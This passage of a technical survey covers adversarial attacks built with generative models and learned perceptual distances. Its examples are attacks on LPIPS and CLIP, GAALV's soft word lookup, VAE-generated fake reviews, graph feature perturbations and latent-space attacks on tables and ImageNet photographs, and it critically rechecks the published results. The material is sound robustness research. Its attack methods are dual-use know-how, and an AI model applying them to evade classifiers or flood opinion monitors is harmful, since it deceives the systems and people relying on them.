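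LPIPS is differentiable, so it can replace the L2 norm in a generator's loss. It can also limit how far an adversarial example may be from the original input x. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) defines adversarial examples as misclassified inputs within a fixed neural perceptual distance of x. It uses a version of LPIPS that omits the learned weights and so needs no human data.

Other measures compare one summary vector per image. CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, turns each image into such a vector. The distance between two images is then √(1 − s), where s is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so a cosine of 0.98 gives a distance of about 0.14. DreamSim joins the vectors of three networks and adjusts them to match human judgements of similarity.

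The usual test of a similarity measure is a forced choice, in which people see a reference image and two alternatives and pick the more similar one. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets of such choices. BAPPS contains 64 × 64 patches with blur, noise and similar distortions, and NIGHTS contains larger synthetic images that differ in pose, colour or number of objects. DreamSim matched people's choices 96.2% of the time on NIGHTS, which it had been trained on, and 73.1% of the time on BAPPS. A good score means that a measure ranks visible differences as people do, but it is weaker evidence about faint perturbations chosen by an optimiser.

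### Attacks on the learned distances

A learned distance is itself a neural network, so it is also vulnerable to adversarial attacks, as *R-LPIPS* (2023) points out. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible perturbations often reverse which of two images a metric ranks as closer to a reference, while human opinion stays the same.

Croce and colleagues measured how far the agreement falls. They altered the reference image by at most 4/255 per value, using 100 steps of a PGD-type search, to make each metric choose the wrong alternative. These are the shares of correct choices on NIGHTS:

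| Metric | No attack | L∞ attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% |
| R-LPIPS, trained on attacked images | 71.6% | 16.2% |
| LipSim, built for provable L2 robustness | 85.1% | 32.8% |
| CLIP after adversarial fine-tuning | 92.3% | 81.9% |

Adversarial fine-tuning trains CLIP on images that an attacker has perturbed within an L∞ limit, here again 4/255. It made CLIP much harder to attack and brought its choices on clean images closer to people's. On BAPPS, however, the fine-tuned model fell from 74.1% to 26.8% under attack, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The training also assumes that no change of up to 4/255 matters to a person, so the improved metric still depends on a pixel norm.

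These attacks make similar images appear far apart. Training a generator with a learned Δ encourages the opposite error, because the loss falls if the generator finds a visible change that the metric measures as small. A separate experiment by Croce and colleagues suggests that such changes exist. They started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels until its CLIP vector matched that of a photograph as closely as possible. With ordinary CLIP, the result was only noise, even though it was close to the photograph by CLIP's distance. With a fine-tuned CLIP, recognisable content from the photograph appeared.

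A sensible precaution is to keep a hard pixel budget alongside the learned distance, and to measure the finished examples with a different metric from the one used in training. Requiring examples to meet both limits excludes more bad ones, but it also excludes good ones that fail either limit, such as shifted images. Accepting examples that meet either limit keeps more of the good ones, but it also admits every bad one that the weaker limit allows. Sharif and colleagues recommend studies with people in addition to any metric.

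### Realism is a different property

An attacker can also use the discriminator of a GAN, a network trained to tell real inputs from generated ones, by adding a penalty whenever it classifies x' as generated. The discriminator usually receives x' without the clean image x, so it can assess only whether x' looks like real data. An x' that looks like a real photograph of a ship incurs no penalty, even if x was a photograph of a truck. If the target model then correctly classifies x' as "ship", the attack code still counts a success, because it compares the output with x's label, "truck".

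| Altered input | Close to x? | Realistic? | Same true label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck with faint noise | yes | not always | yes |
| Truck shifted by one pixel | not in L2 | yes | yes |
| Photograph of a ship in place of the truck | no | yes | no |
| 3 turned into a 5 with 20 pixels | yes, in L0 | yes | no |

A discriminator can reject the unnatural patterns that a norm lets through, but it needs a distance beside it to tie x' to x.

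Adversarial images can also look realistic at distances well beyond the usual perturbation limits. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes attacks that recolour a photograph or change its texture, and a study of how often people preferred the adversarial image, where 0.5 is ideal. For an iterated form of FGSM, the score fell from 0.497 to 0.332 when its average L∞ distance rose to about 0.35, roughly eleven times 8/255. Scores fell much less for stronger versions of the other attacks, from 0.476 to 0.437 for colour and from 0.433 to 0.406 for texture. However, these scores don't measure whether an image keeps its correct label, and a recoloured bird could look entirely natural but belong to another species.

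## Words and graphs

Adding 0.02 to one pixel of a photograph gives another photograph, but a word can't be changed by a small amount. A text classifier turns each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. An attacker can add a small vector to the embedding, but the sum almost never equals the embedding of another word, so it doesn't correspond to any text.

The obvious fix, replacing the sum with the nearest word in the vocabulary, doesn't show the decoder which way to move. As the perturbation grows, the lookup returns the original word until it jumps to a different one, and between jumps its gradient is zero.

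### A soft lookup

For text, Bose and colleagues build GAALV from two LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sequence one item at a time. The first maps the embeddings of a review's words to the code z. The second turns z into one perturbation vector per word. The combination function adds each vector to its word's embedding and picks the word whose embedding is nearest to the result. The altered review has as many words as the original, so the attack can replace words but not insert or delete them.

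One option is to ignore the lookup during training and apply it only to the finished output. The target model then trains the generator on vectors that no text can contain, and many perturbations have no effect afterwards because they are too small to reach another word. Bose and colleagues instead adapt a method that Plötz and Roth (2018), in *Neural Nearest Neighbors Networks*, developed mainly for restoring images. It replaces the nearest word with a weighted average of all the embeddings E(w) in the vocabulary, where word w has the weight

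exp(α_w/τ) / Σ exp(α_v/τ), summed over every word v.

Here α_w is a score for how well w matches the perturbed embedding, and τ is a temperature. As τ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the word with the highest score.

The score α_w in GAALV must be a similarity, such as the negative angle, although Bose and colleagues call it the "angular distance" between the two vectors. The formula gives higher scores more weight, so a distance would favour the word furthest away. Plötz and Roth define the score as the negative of the distance, and *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) describes the same sign change under the name softmin.

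Suppose the vocabulary has three words whose embeddings are unit vectors in a plane: "good" at 0°, "decent" at 30° and "awful" at 90°. The decoder's perturbation rotates "good" to 20°. The perturbed vector is 20° (0.349 radians) from the original embedding of "good", 10° (0.175 radians) from "decent" and 70° (1.222 radians) from "awful".

| Score | τ | good | decent | awful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
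| Negative angle | 1 | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Negative angle | 0.1 | 15% | 85% | under 0.01% |
| Negative angle | 0.01 | about 0% | about 100% | about 0% |
| Angle, as printed | 0.1 | 0.02% | under 0.01% | 99.98% |

With the negative angle and τ = 0.1, turning the arrow a further 2° raises the weight of "decent" from 85% to 92%, so training has a gradient to follow. The hard lookup returns "decent" at every angle from 15° to 60°, so it provides no gradient. At τ = 0.01 the weights barely change either, and the gradient is again too small to be useful.

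A high temperature keeps the gradient but blends too many words. If 20,000 words with vectors orthogonal to the perturbed vector were added to the vocabulary, they would receive 99.96% of the weight at τ = 1 and about 1.5% at τ = 0.1.

The published formula also applies the hard lookup to the weighted average. Producing the final text requires that step, but during training it would block the gradient again, so an implementation has to leave it out then or route the gradient around it. The attack can still fail on the final text if the target model errs on a blend of 85% "decent" and 15% "good" but not on "decent" alone.

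### Results on film reviews

The target model was a single-layer LSTM that classified IMDB reviews as positive or negative. Bose and colleagues allowed the attack to change at most 15% of the words.

| Attack | Training reviews | Test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GAALV, soft lookup | 71% | 61% |
| GAALV, no lookup in training | 9% | 20% |
| GAALV-AE, soft lookup | 44% | 45% |
| GAALV-AE, no lookup in training | 6% | 18% |
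| FGSM | 32% | not reported |
| DeepFool | 36% | not reported |

The soft lookup accounts for most of GAALV's success. It seems to help the generator learn the attack, although Bose and colleagues say it is crucial for preventing overfitting. In their results, the generator without it failed even on the reviews it had trained on, so it had not learned the attack. Among the four versions, only GAALV with the soft lookup had a lower success rate on new reviews than on training reviews, the usual sign of overfitting.

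Both versions without the soft lookup did better on new reviews than on old ones, by 11 and 12 points. This may be because the classifier makes more mistakes on new reviews even without an attack, and the percentages include those mistakes as successes. If so, 61% overstates what the attack achieved.

The figures for FGSM and DeepFool come from another study, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, in which Ren, Lin and colleagues tested both attacks on their own convolutional text classifier. For each input, DeepFool searches for the shortest way across a decision boundary. On IMDB the order reverses, with FGSM at 36.2% and DeepFool at 23.9%. GAALV's lead over both is large, but the studies differ too much to tell how much of it comes from the method.

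### Near in embedding space, opposite in meaning

GAALV measures closeness by the L2 distance between embeddings, and the target model's embeddings started out as GloVe vectors. GloVe learns its vectors from how often words occur together. "Good" and "bad" both appear before "film" and after "really", so their vectors can be close even though the words have opposite meanings. Further training on sentiment may move the two apart, but it isn't guaranteed to do so for every such pair.

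The limit on changed words doesn't solve this. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes one word, well under 15% of a typical review, and can reverse the meaning of a short one. The misclassification loss makes such swaps more likely, because replacing positive words with negative ones is a direct way to lower the classifier's score for "positive". The attack code would count the reversed review as a success, just as it counts a 3 redrawn as a 5.

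In *AdvExpander*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020) asked people to label the output of TextFooler, which takes its synonyms from embeddings that earlier researchers had adjusted to fit known relations between words. Three workers labelled each text. For 200 film reviews, the majority's label matched the original label on 88.0% of the unaltered texts and 84.0% of the altered ones. For 200 pairs of questions, which workers labelled by whether both ask the same thing, agreement fell from 85.0% to 71.5%. TextFooler had, for example, changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer".

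Long reviews probably keep their sentiment after a few bad substitutions because they express the same opinion many times. GAALV's reviews may have kept theirs equally well, but Bose and colleagues report no human labels, so we don't know what share of their successful attacks preserved the original sentiment.

The number of changed words is also a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Singh and Brownlee (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, used GloVe to propose replacements in a genetic algorithm. Their attack changed nearly twice as many words as the two methods they compared it with, but the texts it produced were only slightly less semantically similar to the originals.

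### Writing adversarial texts from nothing

Ren and colleagues use a conditional VAE to generate whole reviews in a requested class rather than altering existing ones. The attack succeeds if the target model assigns the generated review to the other class. Someone trying to flood an opinion-monitoring system would therefore not need to collect real reviews to alter.

During training the encoder does read a real review. It compresses the review into a Gaussian code z, and the decoder receives z together with an embedding of the class and writes a review word by word. The generator minimises

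reconstruction loss + α · KL + φ · (−log P(t|x')) + discriminator terms.

The first two terms are the usual VAE loss. The third is the targeted cross-entropy loss, where t is the wrong class that the target model should choose.

Picking a word blocks the gradient here too, so Ren and colleagues use the Gumbel-Softmax. They add random noise to the decoder's word scores and pass a weighted average of embeddings to the target model. The weights depend on the decoder's scores for the next word, rather than on closeness to a perturbed word as in GAALV's soft lookup.

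The decoder can also ignore z, because during training it receives the preceding words of the real review and can often predict the next one from them. To discourage this, Ren and colleagues raise α gradually from 0 to 1 and randomly drop some of those words.

#### A discriminator for each class

As with images, a single discriminator would accept a realistic example of the wrong class, so Ren and colleagues train one discriminator per class. For class k, the discriminator D_k tries to raise

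log D_k(x) + log(1 − D_k(x')),

averaged over real reviews x of class k and generated reviews x' that are supposed to belong to it. The generator tries to lower the same quantity. The positive discriminator sees only positive reviews as real examples, so a negative review should look fake to it.

Ren and colleagues trained on IMDB and on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of 10,662 short film reviews. To measure validity, they read 100 generated texts per setting and judged whether each belonged to the requested class.

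| Data | Discriminators | Attack success | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | yes | 90.2% | 75% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | no | 94.1% | 15% |
| IMDB | yes | 93.9% | 73% |
| IMDB | no | 94.3% | 12% |

Without discriminators, the generator reduced the adversarial loss by putting words such as "bad" into reviews that were supposed to be positive. The target model classified them as negative, as a person would. These reviews still counted as successful attacks, because the attack success rate only compares the model's prediction with the requested class.

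With discriminators, the share of texts that both fool the model and have the right label must be lower than the success rate. If validity covers only the human judgement, that share on Rotten Tomatoes is between 65% (if no text both fails to fool the model and has the wrong label) and 75%. Ren and colleagues' definition of validity also mentions the model's error, and if validity requires both, the share is 75%. With only 100 texts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

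The texts without discriminators were also much less fluent. On Rotten Tomatoes, Ren and colleagues report a perplexity of 7.32 without discriminators and 2.79 with them. Their formula gives the logarithm of the usual perplexity, so if they used natural logarithms, the usual values are about 1,500 and 16.

The same network can rewrite a given review. Its rewrites fooled the target model on 87.1% of Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 92.8% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than TextBugger, which misspells or replaces important words (85.1% and 90.5%). After one to three hours of training, the network took 0.014 seconds to rewrite each text, compared with 0.05 for TextBugger. But it could change any number of words, and one of the printed examples replaces "read the novel" with "love the book". These rates are therefore not comparable with GAALV's under its 15% limit.

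#### Close to what?

When a generator starts from a random code, there is no original text x, so Δ(x, x') can't be computed. The discriminators instead push the generated text to be close to the whole set of real reviews in the requested class. The text need not share any words with a particular review, and on average fewer than 18% of its four-word sequences occurred in the training data.

The true label is harder to establish when the text is generated from scratch. A lightly edited positive review is probably still positive, but a new text has only the label the attacker asked for. The discriminators are also classifiers and can make the same mistakes as the target model. The generator in effect searches for texts on which the discriminators and the target model disagree, and only a human reader can decide which is right.

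### Later attacks with text codes

AdvExpander keeps every word of the original and inserts phrases generated by a conditional VAE. For example, it adds "despite higher fees" to a question about the best way to send mass emails. Shao and colleagues trained the VAE on a large corpus of ordinary sentences. For each attack, they adjust only a small network that chooses the latent code, and a KL term keeps the network's distribution over codes near the one the VAE learned. This term favours codes that the decoder can turn into grammatical phrases, whereas GAALV's KL term pulls codes towards a standard Gaussian whether or not they decode into good text.

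On IMDB, the attack lowered the accuracy of BERT, a large pretrained language model, from 92.0% to 16.4%. The successful examples grew from 257 to 291 words on average, or by 13%. Human labels matched the original ones on 84.5% of the altered reviews, about the same as for TextFooler, and on 80.0% of the altered question pairs, compared with 71.5% for TextFooler. The attack needs a new search for each text, with up to 400 queries to the target model for a film review.

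Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, rewrite whole texts with a VAE built from BERT and GPT-2. They add Gaussian noise to the original text's latent code and learn the mean of the noise from the class probabilities the target model returns. Their objective combines the margin loss with a penalty based on BERTScore, which matches each word of the original to the most similar word in the new text, taking context into account. With a larger penalty, the new texts were more similar to the originals, but fewer attacks succeeded.

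The attack succeeded on 62.2% of the IMDB reviews that BERT had classified correctly, using up to 1,000 queries per review. Decoding noisy codes without any feedback from BERT succeeded on 40.1%, so unguided rewriting accounts for much of the effect. Moraffah and Liu say they left out the similarity penalty when comparing search methods, but the success and similarity figures in that comparison are identical to those in the main results, so it is unclear whether the 62.2% was obtained with the penalty.

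A decoder that rewrites the text can also lose its content before the attack begins. In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024) used a deterministic encoder and decoder on news stories and applied FGSM to the code. Their decoder turned a story about American cyclists winning medals into one about Indian cricket, which they accept as a reconstruction because both are sports news. Even by this loose standard, the attack succeeded on only 15% of world news stories and 33% of science and technology stories.

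Diffusion models have rarely been used to attack text classifiers. The 2026 survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* describes one early attack and calls the area "essentially uncultivated".

### Changing the features of a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them. In Cora and CiteSeer, the nodes are scientific papers, the links are citations, and the classifier assigns each paper to a field. Bose and colleagues don't change the links, only the nodes' features, which are the numbers that describe each paper.

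The target model is a one-layer graph convolutional network, which classifies a node from a weighted sum of its own features and its neighbours'. In the standard design, a node with d links gives its own features a weight of 1/(d + 1) and those of a neighbour with e links a weight of 1/√((d + 1)(e + 1)). For example, a node with 3 links gives its own features a weight of 1/4 and those of a neighbour with 15 links a weight of 1/8.

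A direct attack adds the perturbation to the target node, so x' = x + δ. An influencer attack can change only other nodes, so x' = x + b · δ, where b is 1 for nodes the attacker controls and 0 for the rest. Bose and colleagues picked five random neighbours for each target. If a target had fewer than five, they added random nodes from the attacker's set to reach five, but those not linked to the target could not affect a one-layer network's output for it.

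The baseline is NetAttack, a per-input search by Zügner and colleagues. The results are averages over five runs:

| Attack | Cora, training | Cora, test | CiteSeer, training | CiteSeer, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, GAALV | 88% | 91% | 81% | 82% |
| Direct, GAALV-AE | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| Direct, NetAttack | 99% | not reported | 99% | not reported |
| Influencer, GAALV | 62% | not reported | 54% | not reported |
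| Influencer, GAALV-AE | 60% | not reported | 52% | not reported |
| Influencer, NetAttack | 33% | not reported | 38% | not reported |

The deterministic version performs better in every direct comparison. When one good perturbation per node is easy to find, random variation in the latent code mostly makes the generator more likely to miss it. GAALV matches the deterministic version only with repeated draws.

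GAALV leads the deterministic version by two percentage points in the influencer attacks. The workshop paper by Bose and colleagues lists 40 target nodes, so each node is worth 2.5 points and the lead is less than one node per run. Bose and colleagues describe this lead as slightly better generalisation, although they report influencer results only for training nodes. They also say the deterministic version wins the direct attacks "by a similar margin", but its lead is two points on Cora and ten on CiteSeer.

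The large gap to NetAttack in the influencer setting is more impressive, but the table gives no distances, and λ was only 0.01. The two attacks may also have been allowed different kinds of changes. In the usual versions of these datasets, each feature is 1 if the paper contains a certain word and 0 if it does not. NetAttack was designed to switch such features between 0 and 1, but GAALV adds real numbers to them and never rounds the result, so a feature could become 0.3. If Bose and colleagues used the usual features, their graph attack does not address the problem that the soft lookup was meant to solve for text.

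The test nodes are also less new to GAALV than test images are to an image model. They belong to the same graph as the training nodes, and GAALV's encoder is a graph convolutional network, so it may have processed their features during training because they neighbour training nodes.

Most later trained attackers add nodes instead of editing existing ones. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) trains a model that attaches one new node to the graph and can attack targets it did not train on. *Let Graph be the Go Board* (2022) trains its node injector by reinforcement learning, without gradients from the target model. According to *PEANUT* (2026), however, much of the work on node injection still repeats compute-intensive optimisation or reinforcement learning for every graph instead of reusing a trained attacker.

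*Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses a generator that maps node features to a perturbation whose norm may not exceed a fixed budget, a hard limit that GAALV lacks. The classifier trains against this perturbation. *DefenseVGAE* (2020) uses a variational graph autoencoder only to protect a node classifier when an attacker has changed the graph's links.

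## Attacks through a model first trained on clean data

GAALV trains its encoder and decoder against the target model, and its latent code describes a perturbation. An attacker can instead train a variational autoencoder on clean data, without a target model, so that the latent code z describes the data. To attack an input x, the attacker encodes it, changes the code and decodes the result into x'. A variant retrains the decoder instead of changing the code.

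Changing the code usually requires a new search for every input, which is slower than using a trained generator. The main advantage is realism, because a small change to the code alters what the picture shows, while a search over pixels tends to cover the picture in noise.

### Searching over the code

Let d be the decoder, μ(x) the mean code that the encoder returns for x, and v the change to that code. A typical search minimises

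λ · misclassification loss( d(μ(x) + v) ) + ‖v‖₂².

This is the Carlini-Wagner attack applied to the code instead of the pixels. The formula contains no distance between x and x', so how close they are depends on how the decoder's output responds to v. For a small v, the output changes by about J·v, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) lists how fast each output value changes with each number in the code. If the decoder stretches one direction of the code by a factor of 20 and another by 0.5, a step of 0.1 changes the output by 2 along the first and 0.05 along the second. Limiting v therefore limits the change to the input only loosely.

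Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LatentStealth*, use this approximation in an attack on models that estimate a person's pose from a photograph. Their derivation equates the decoded clean code d(μ(x)) with x itself, but a VAE almost never returns its input exactly. The full difference has two parts:

x' − x = [ d(μ(x)) − x ] + [ d(μ(x) + v) − d(μ(x)) ].

The first part is reconstruction error, which is there before the attack begins. Only the second part comes from the attack.

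Searching through the decoder also takes a lot of memory. For one pose model it used about 44 GB and raised the average error in the body's surface by 10%. Li and colleagues therefore use latent-space noise only to start the perturbation, then refine it in pixel space. This used about 8 GB and more than doubled the error.

### The data manifold

A 32 × 32 image filled with random colours would almost certainly look like static, because realistic images occupy a thin region of the space of all images, called the data manifold. A perturbation found by searching over pixels usually moves the image out of this region. A decoder trained on real images has learned to produce outputs in or near it, so the argument for latent attacks is that x' will stay there however the search changes the code. A detector of unusual inputs would then miss x', and the target model would be making an error on an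 input it ought to handle.

Dia and colleagues illustrate this with 1,600 points on a sheet rolled up in three dimensions. They add a second encoder to a VAE and train it to output altered codes that stay close to the originals. In their plots, these codes follow the rolled sheet, while the codes of examples made with PGD lie away from it. However, they computed the PGD codes with their own encoder, which had learned to represent points on the sheet and might place other points badly.

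Stutz, Hein and Schiele connected such examples to ordinary accuracy in 2019. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) summarises their result as showing that robustness and generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data, can coexist if the perturbations follow the data distribution. In the ideal case, x' is an input that the data source could have produced, so if the model gets it wrong, x' is an ordinary test error found by a search. Training on such errors should help accuracy, whereas training on noisy images that never occur in practice may not.

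Even in the ideal case, high accuracy still leaves these errors close to a typical input. Suppose the code consists of 16 independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the model errs only when the first exceeds 2.33. That happens for 1% of codes, so the model is 99% accurate. A code whose first number is zero is still only 2.33 away from an error, while two random codes are about 5.7 apart. Reducing the error rate tenfold, to 0.1%, moves the boundary only to 3.09.

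### Where the argument fails

A realistic x' may have a different true label, since moving along the manifold from a 3 eventually leads to a 5. Dia and colleagues asked people whether their adversarial examples were similar to the originals. Ten people answered yes for every MNIST example, but only 60.4% of the answers for sentence pairs were yes.

The decoder's outputs are also reliable only for codes like those it saw in training. They are unreliable for codes far from the origin and for codes in the gaps that a weak KL term can leave between groups. If the codes of two classes form separate groups, an attack search tends to end in the gap between them, because the margin loss leaves examples close to the class boundary. Ordinary VAE training does nothing to make the decoder's output realistic there.

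The third difficulty is distance. Reconstruction error limits how close x' can get to x, as it did for Baluja and Fischer's redrawing networks, and a budget below that limit rules out every output of the decoder. An attacker can avoid this by adding only the second part of the difference above to the clean input:

x' = x + d(μ(x) + v) − d(μ(x)).

Now v = 0 returns x exactly. But x' is no longer a decoder output, so the earlier reason for expecting it to lie on the manifold does not apply.

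### Attacks on tables

Tables mix numbers with categories, and the L2 distance is poorly suited to this mixture. Software usually represents a category with three possible values as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). Any switch between them has an L2 length of √2, about 1.41, whether it replaces one university degree with a similar one or with no schooling at all. Numerical columns can change by any amount. An attack limited to an L2 distance of 1 can therefore never change a category. With a limit of 1.5, it can change one category or move a standardised number by one and a half standard deviations. If ages have a standard deviation of 13 years, the latter is enough to raise an age from 30 to nearly 50.

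He and colleagues avoid the problem by searching in the latent space of a VAE. Its encoder converts each category to a learned vector, combines these vectors with the numerical columns, and outputs a code z of 8 or 16 numbers. For each categorical column, the decoder outputs a probability for every value, and the most probable value goes into the finished row. During training, a small classifier also predicts the row's class from z, which separates the codes of different classes. The attack then minimises the objective given earlier, with λ = 1 and up to 300 gradient steps per row.

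He and colleagues tested the attack on six tabular datasets and three kinds of classifier. The table shows the results for the simplest classifier, a multilayer perceptron. The success rate is the share of 500 test rows (152 for German credit and 497 for Covertype) for which the classifier's answer differs from the true label. In-distribution success is their own measure of how often an attack succeeds without producing a statistical outlier.

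| Data | PGD, success | PGD, in distribution | VAE attack, success | VAE attack, in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 95.8% | 20.8% | 51.0% | 42.6% |
| Phishing websites | 96.8% | 0.0% | 98.0% | 80.6% |
| German credit | 89.5% | 70.4% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Electricity prices | 62.6% | 62.6% | 80.2% | 77.8% |
| Pendigits (pen strokes) | 85.4% | 85.0% | 90.8% | 85.8% |
| Covertype (forests) | 95.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% | 56.7% |

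On Adult, the VAE attack fools the classifier about half as often as PGD but has twice the in-distribution success. On electricity prices and pen strokes, PGD produces almost no outliers, so any advantage of the VAE attack there comes from fooling the classifier more often.

The attack has a low success rate on German credit. That table has only 1,000 rows, and the VAE reproduces just 74% of the categories correctly, so nearly three of the eleven categories in a typical row are wrong before the attack starts. He and colleagues blame this poor reconstruction, but their explanation seems incomplete, because random errors in a row should make the classifier err more often. Perhaps the decoder returns similar, typical rows for many different codes, which would give the search few distinct rows to try.

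The true label of an altered example is particularly uncertain for tabular data. Nobody can tell the correct income from an altered census row the way they can recognise an altered digit. If the attack gives someone a better job and more working hours, a prediction of higher income may well be right. Separating the classes in the latent space increases the risk that the true label has changed, since a code that moves towards the other class may decode into a genuine member of it.

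The attack also changes several columns at once, an average of 4.66 of the 12 on Adult. Penalizing the total change reduced it from 4.45 to 2.55 and lowered the success rate from 51% to 29%, but the average number of altered columns fell only to 4.55. Reconstruction may explain this. A decoder almost never returns a number exactly, so Adult's four numerical columns may all count as altered in every row, regardless of the attack.

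### Checking the in-distribution measure

To identify outliers, He and colleagues compare the altered code z' with the codes of the training data. If those codes have mean m and covariance matrix S, the Mahalanobis distance is

D = √( (z' − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z' − m) ).

In one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations between z' and the mean. When the codes are Gaussian, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the code has dimensions. One can therefore flag a row as an outlier if its D² exceeds the 95th percentile of that distribution.

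The published formula compares D rather than D² with that value. For Adult, which has 16-dimensional codes, the threshold is 26.3. The correct test flags a row when D² exceeds 26.3 or, equivalently, when D exceeds about 5.1. The published formula flags a row only when D exceeds 26.3, although D is typically about 4 for ordinary rows.

The results suggest that the experiments used the looser test. The correct test should flag about 5% of rows, or 25 out of 500, even without an attack, but He and colleagues report an outlier rate of 0.0% for FGSM against all three classifiers on electricity prices. Codes that are far from Gaussian could also produce this result. If the looser test is the cause, the true outlier rates are higher than reported for every attack.

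They then calculate in-distribution success by multiplying the average success rate by the share of rows that are not outliers. This product equals the share of rows that meet both conditions only if success is unrelated to being an outlier. For the VAE attack on Adult, with 51.0% success and 16.5% outliers, the true share could be anywhere from 34.5% to 51.0%. For PGD, it is between 17.6% and 21.8%. The lowest possible share for the VAE attack is higher than the highest for PGD, so the shortcut does not change their ranking on Adult.

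The choice of latent space matters more, because the attack keeps v small and the measure then gives better scores to codes that are near the others in that same space. PGD's rows must first pass through an encoder that was not trained on anything like them. A fairer test would use a model of the data that played no part in the attack, or explicit rules, such as one that rejects a row describing a six-year-old with a doctorate.

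The distance D is also a poor guide when the codes form separate groups, which the additional classifier encourages. Suppose the codes of two classes lie around −3 and 3 on a line, each with a spread of 0.5. The overall mean is 0, so a code at 0 has a D of zero and looks ordinary, even though no training code is near it.

He and colleagues also ran PGD in the latent space of the same VAE. Against the multilayer perceptron on Adult, 79.4% of the resulting examples were outliers, compared with 78.2% for PGD run directly on the columns. By this measure, working in a latent space is not enough to keep examples in distribution. Part of the high rate may be an artefact, because PGD moves every dimension of the code by the same amount. If a dimension hardly varies in the training data, a small step along it gives a very large D, even if the decoder ignores that dimension and the row stays the same.

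### Attacking photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder

For photographs, an attacker does not need to train a VAE. *Latent Transfer Attack* uses the one from Stable Diffusion, which already encodes a wide range of images, and looks for changes that transfer to other classifiers. For each photograph it minimises

−(average cross-entropy of the true label) + 10 · average of max( |x'ᵢ − xᵢ| − 16/255, 0 ).

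The first average is taken over random resizings and crops of the decoded image, because the VAE outputs 256 × 256 pixels and most of the classifiers take 224 × 224. The second is taken over all the colour values in the image. Each search takes 150 steps, and the attack blurs the accumulated change to the code after every tenth step.

The budget of 16/255 is soft, and the gain from a successful attack can outweigh the penalty for exceeding it. If every value exceeded the budget by 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels, the penalty would be 0.5, but lowering the probability of the true label from 1% to 0.1% would improve the first term by 2.3.

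With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded on an average of 89.9% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs across nine classifiers, compared with 83.4% for P2FA, the best of seven other attacks. Excluding the surrogate, which is one of the nine, the averages are 88.7% and 81.3%. The whole advantage comes from the four vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The attack averaged 86.5% on them, and no other attack exceeded 72.8%. P2FA was slightly to moderately better on each of the four remaining convolutional networks.

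#### What it costs in image quality

*Latent Transfer Attack* reports the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of squared error that is higher when two images are more alike. The table converts it to the typical change per colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. In a separate study, eight people viewed images one at a time and judged whether each was original or modified.

| Image | Average success | PSNR | Typical change | Judged original |
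|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | not reported | not applicable | 0 | 91.5% |
| Encoded and decoded, no attack | 10.2% | 26.0 dB | 12.8 levels | not reported |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 89.9% | 22.3 dB | 19.7 levels | 19.0% |
| P2FA | 83.4% | 26.9 dB | 11.5 levels | 11.5% |
| GI-FGSM, an iterated FGSM | 52.2% | 25.9 dB | 13.0 levels | 19.2% |
| DiffAttack, based on a diffusion model | 51.1% | 23.3 dB | 17.4 levels | 57.0% |

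Passing a photograph through the VAE without attacking it changes the pixels more than P2FA's finished attack does, so reconstruction sets a large minimum distance. An image within a hard budget of 8/255 would have a PSNR of at least 30.1 dB. The average reconstruction falls below that, so it would exceed the budget even without an attack.

The finished attack also exceeds its nominal budget. Its images have an average PSNR of 22.3 dB, but every image would have at least 24.0 dB if no value changed by more than 16/255. The success rate stays between about 89.5% and 89.9% as the nominal budget changes from 4/255 to 32/255, which confirms that the penalty does little to restrain the search. The attack is therefore not compared with P2FA at equal distance.

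The most impressive result has the same problem. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, average success was 98.4%, 19 points above the best alternative. *Latent Transfer Attack* attributes this to VGG-16's generic features. However, the PSNR fell to 18.75 dB, which means pixel values typically changed by 29 levels, so larger perturbations probably explain some of the gain.

The attack's images look better than their pixel distance would suggest. Their LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance, is about the same as P2FA's (0.235 against 0.232). People mistook them for originals somewhat more often than P2FA's images, but still recognised four out of five as modified. DiffAttack's images were mistaken for originals three times as often as this attack's, though they fooled far fewer classifiers.

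#### Low frequencies

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, where low frequencies are broad, gradual changes of brightness and high frequencies are fine texture. *Latent Transfer Attack* breaks down the perturbation x' − x in this way for 100 photographs and finds that the energy of its perturbations is much more concentrated in low frequencies than the energy of the other attacks' perturbations. A decoder turns each position of the code into a patch of pixels, so a change to the code spreads over an area of the image.

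The proposed explanation for the good transfer is that different architectures are sensitive to the same broad patterns, while fine noise exploits quirks of a single network. This would also explain why the attack succeeds against defences that try to clean an image before classifying it. When a diffusion model first removed noise from the image, the attack still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the best alternative.

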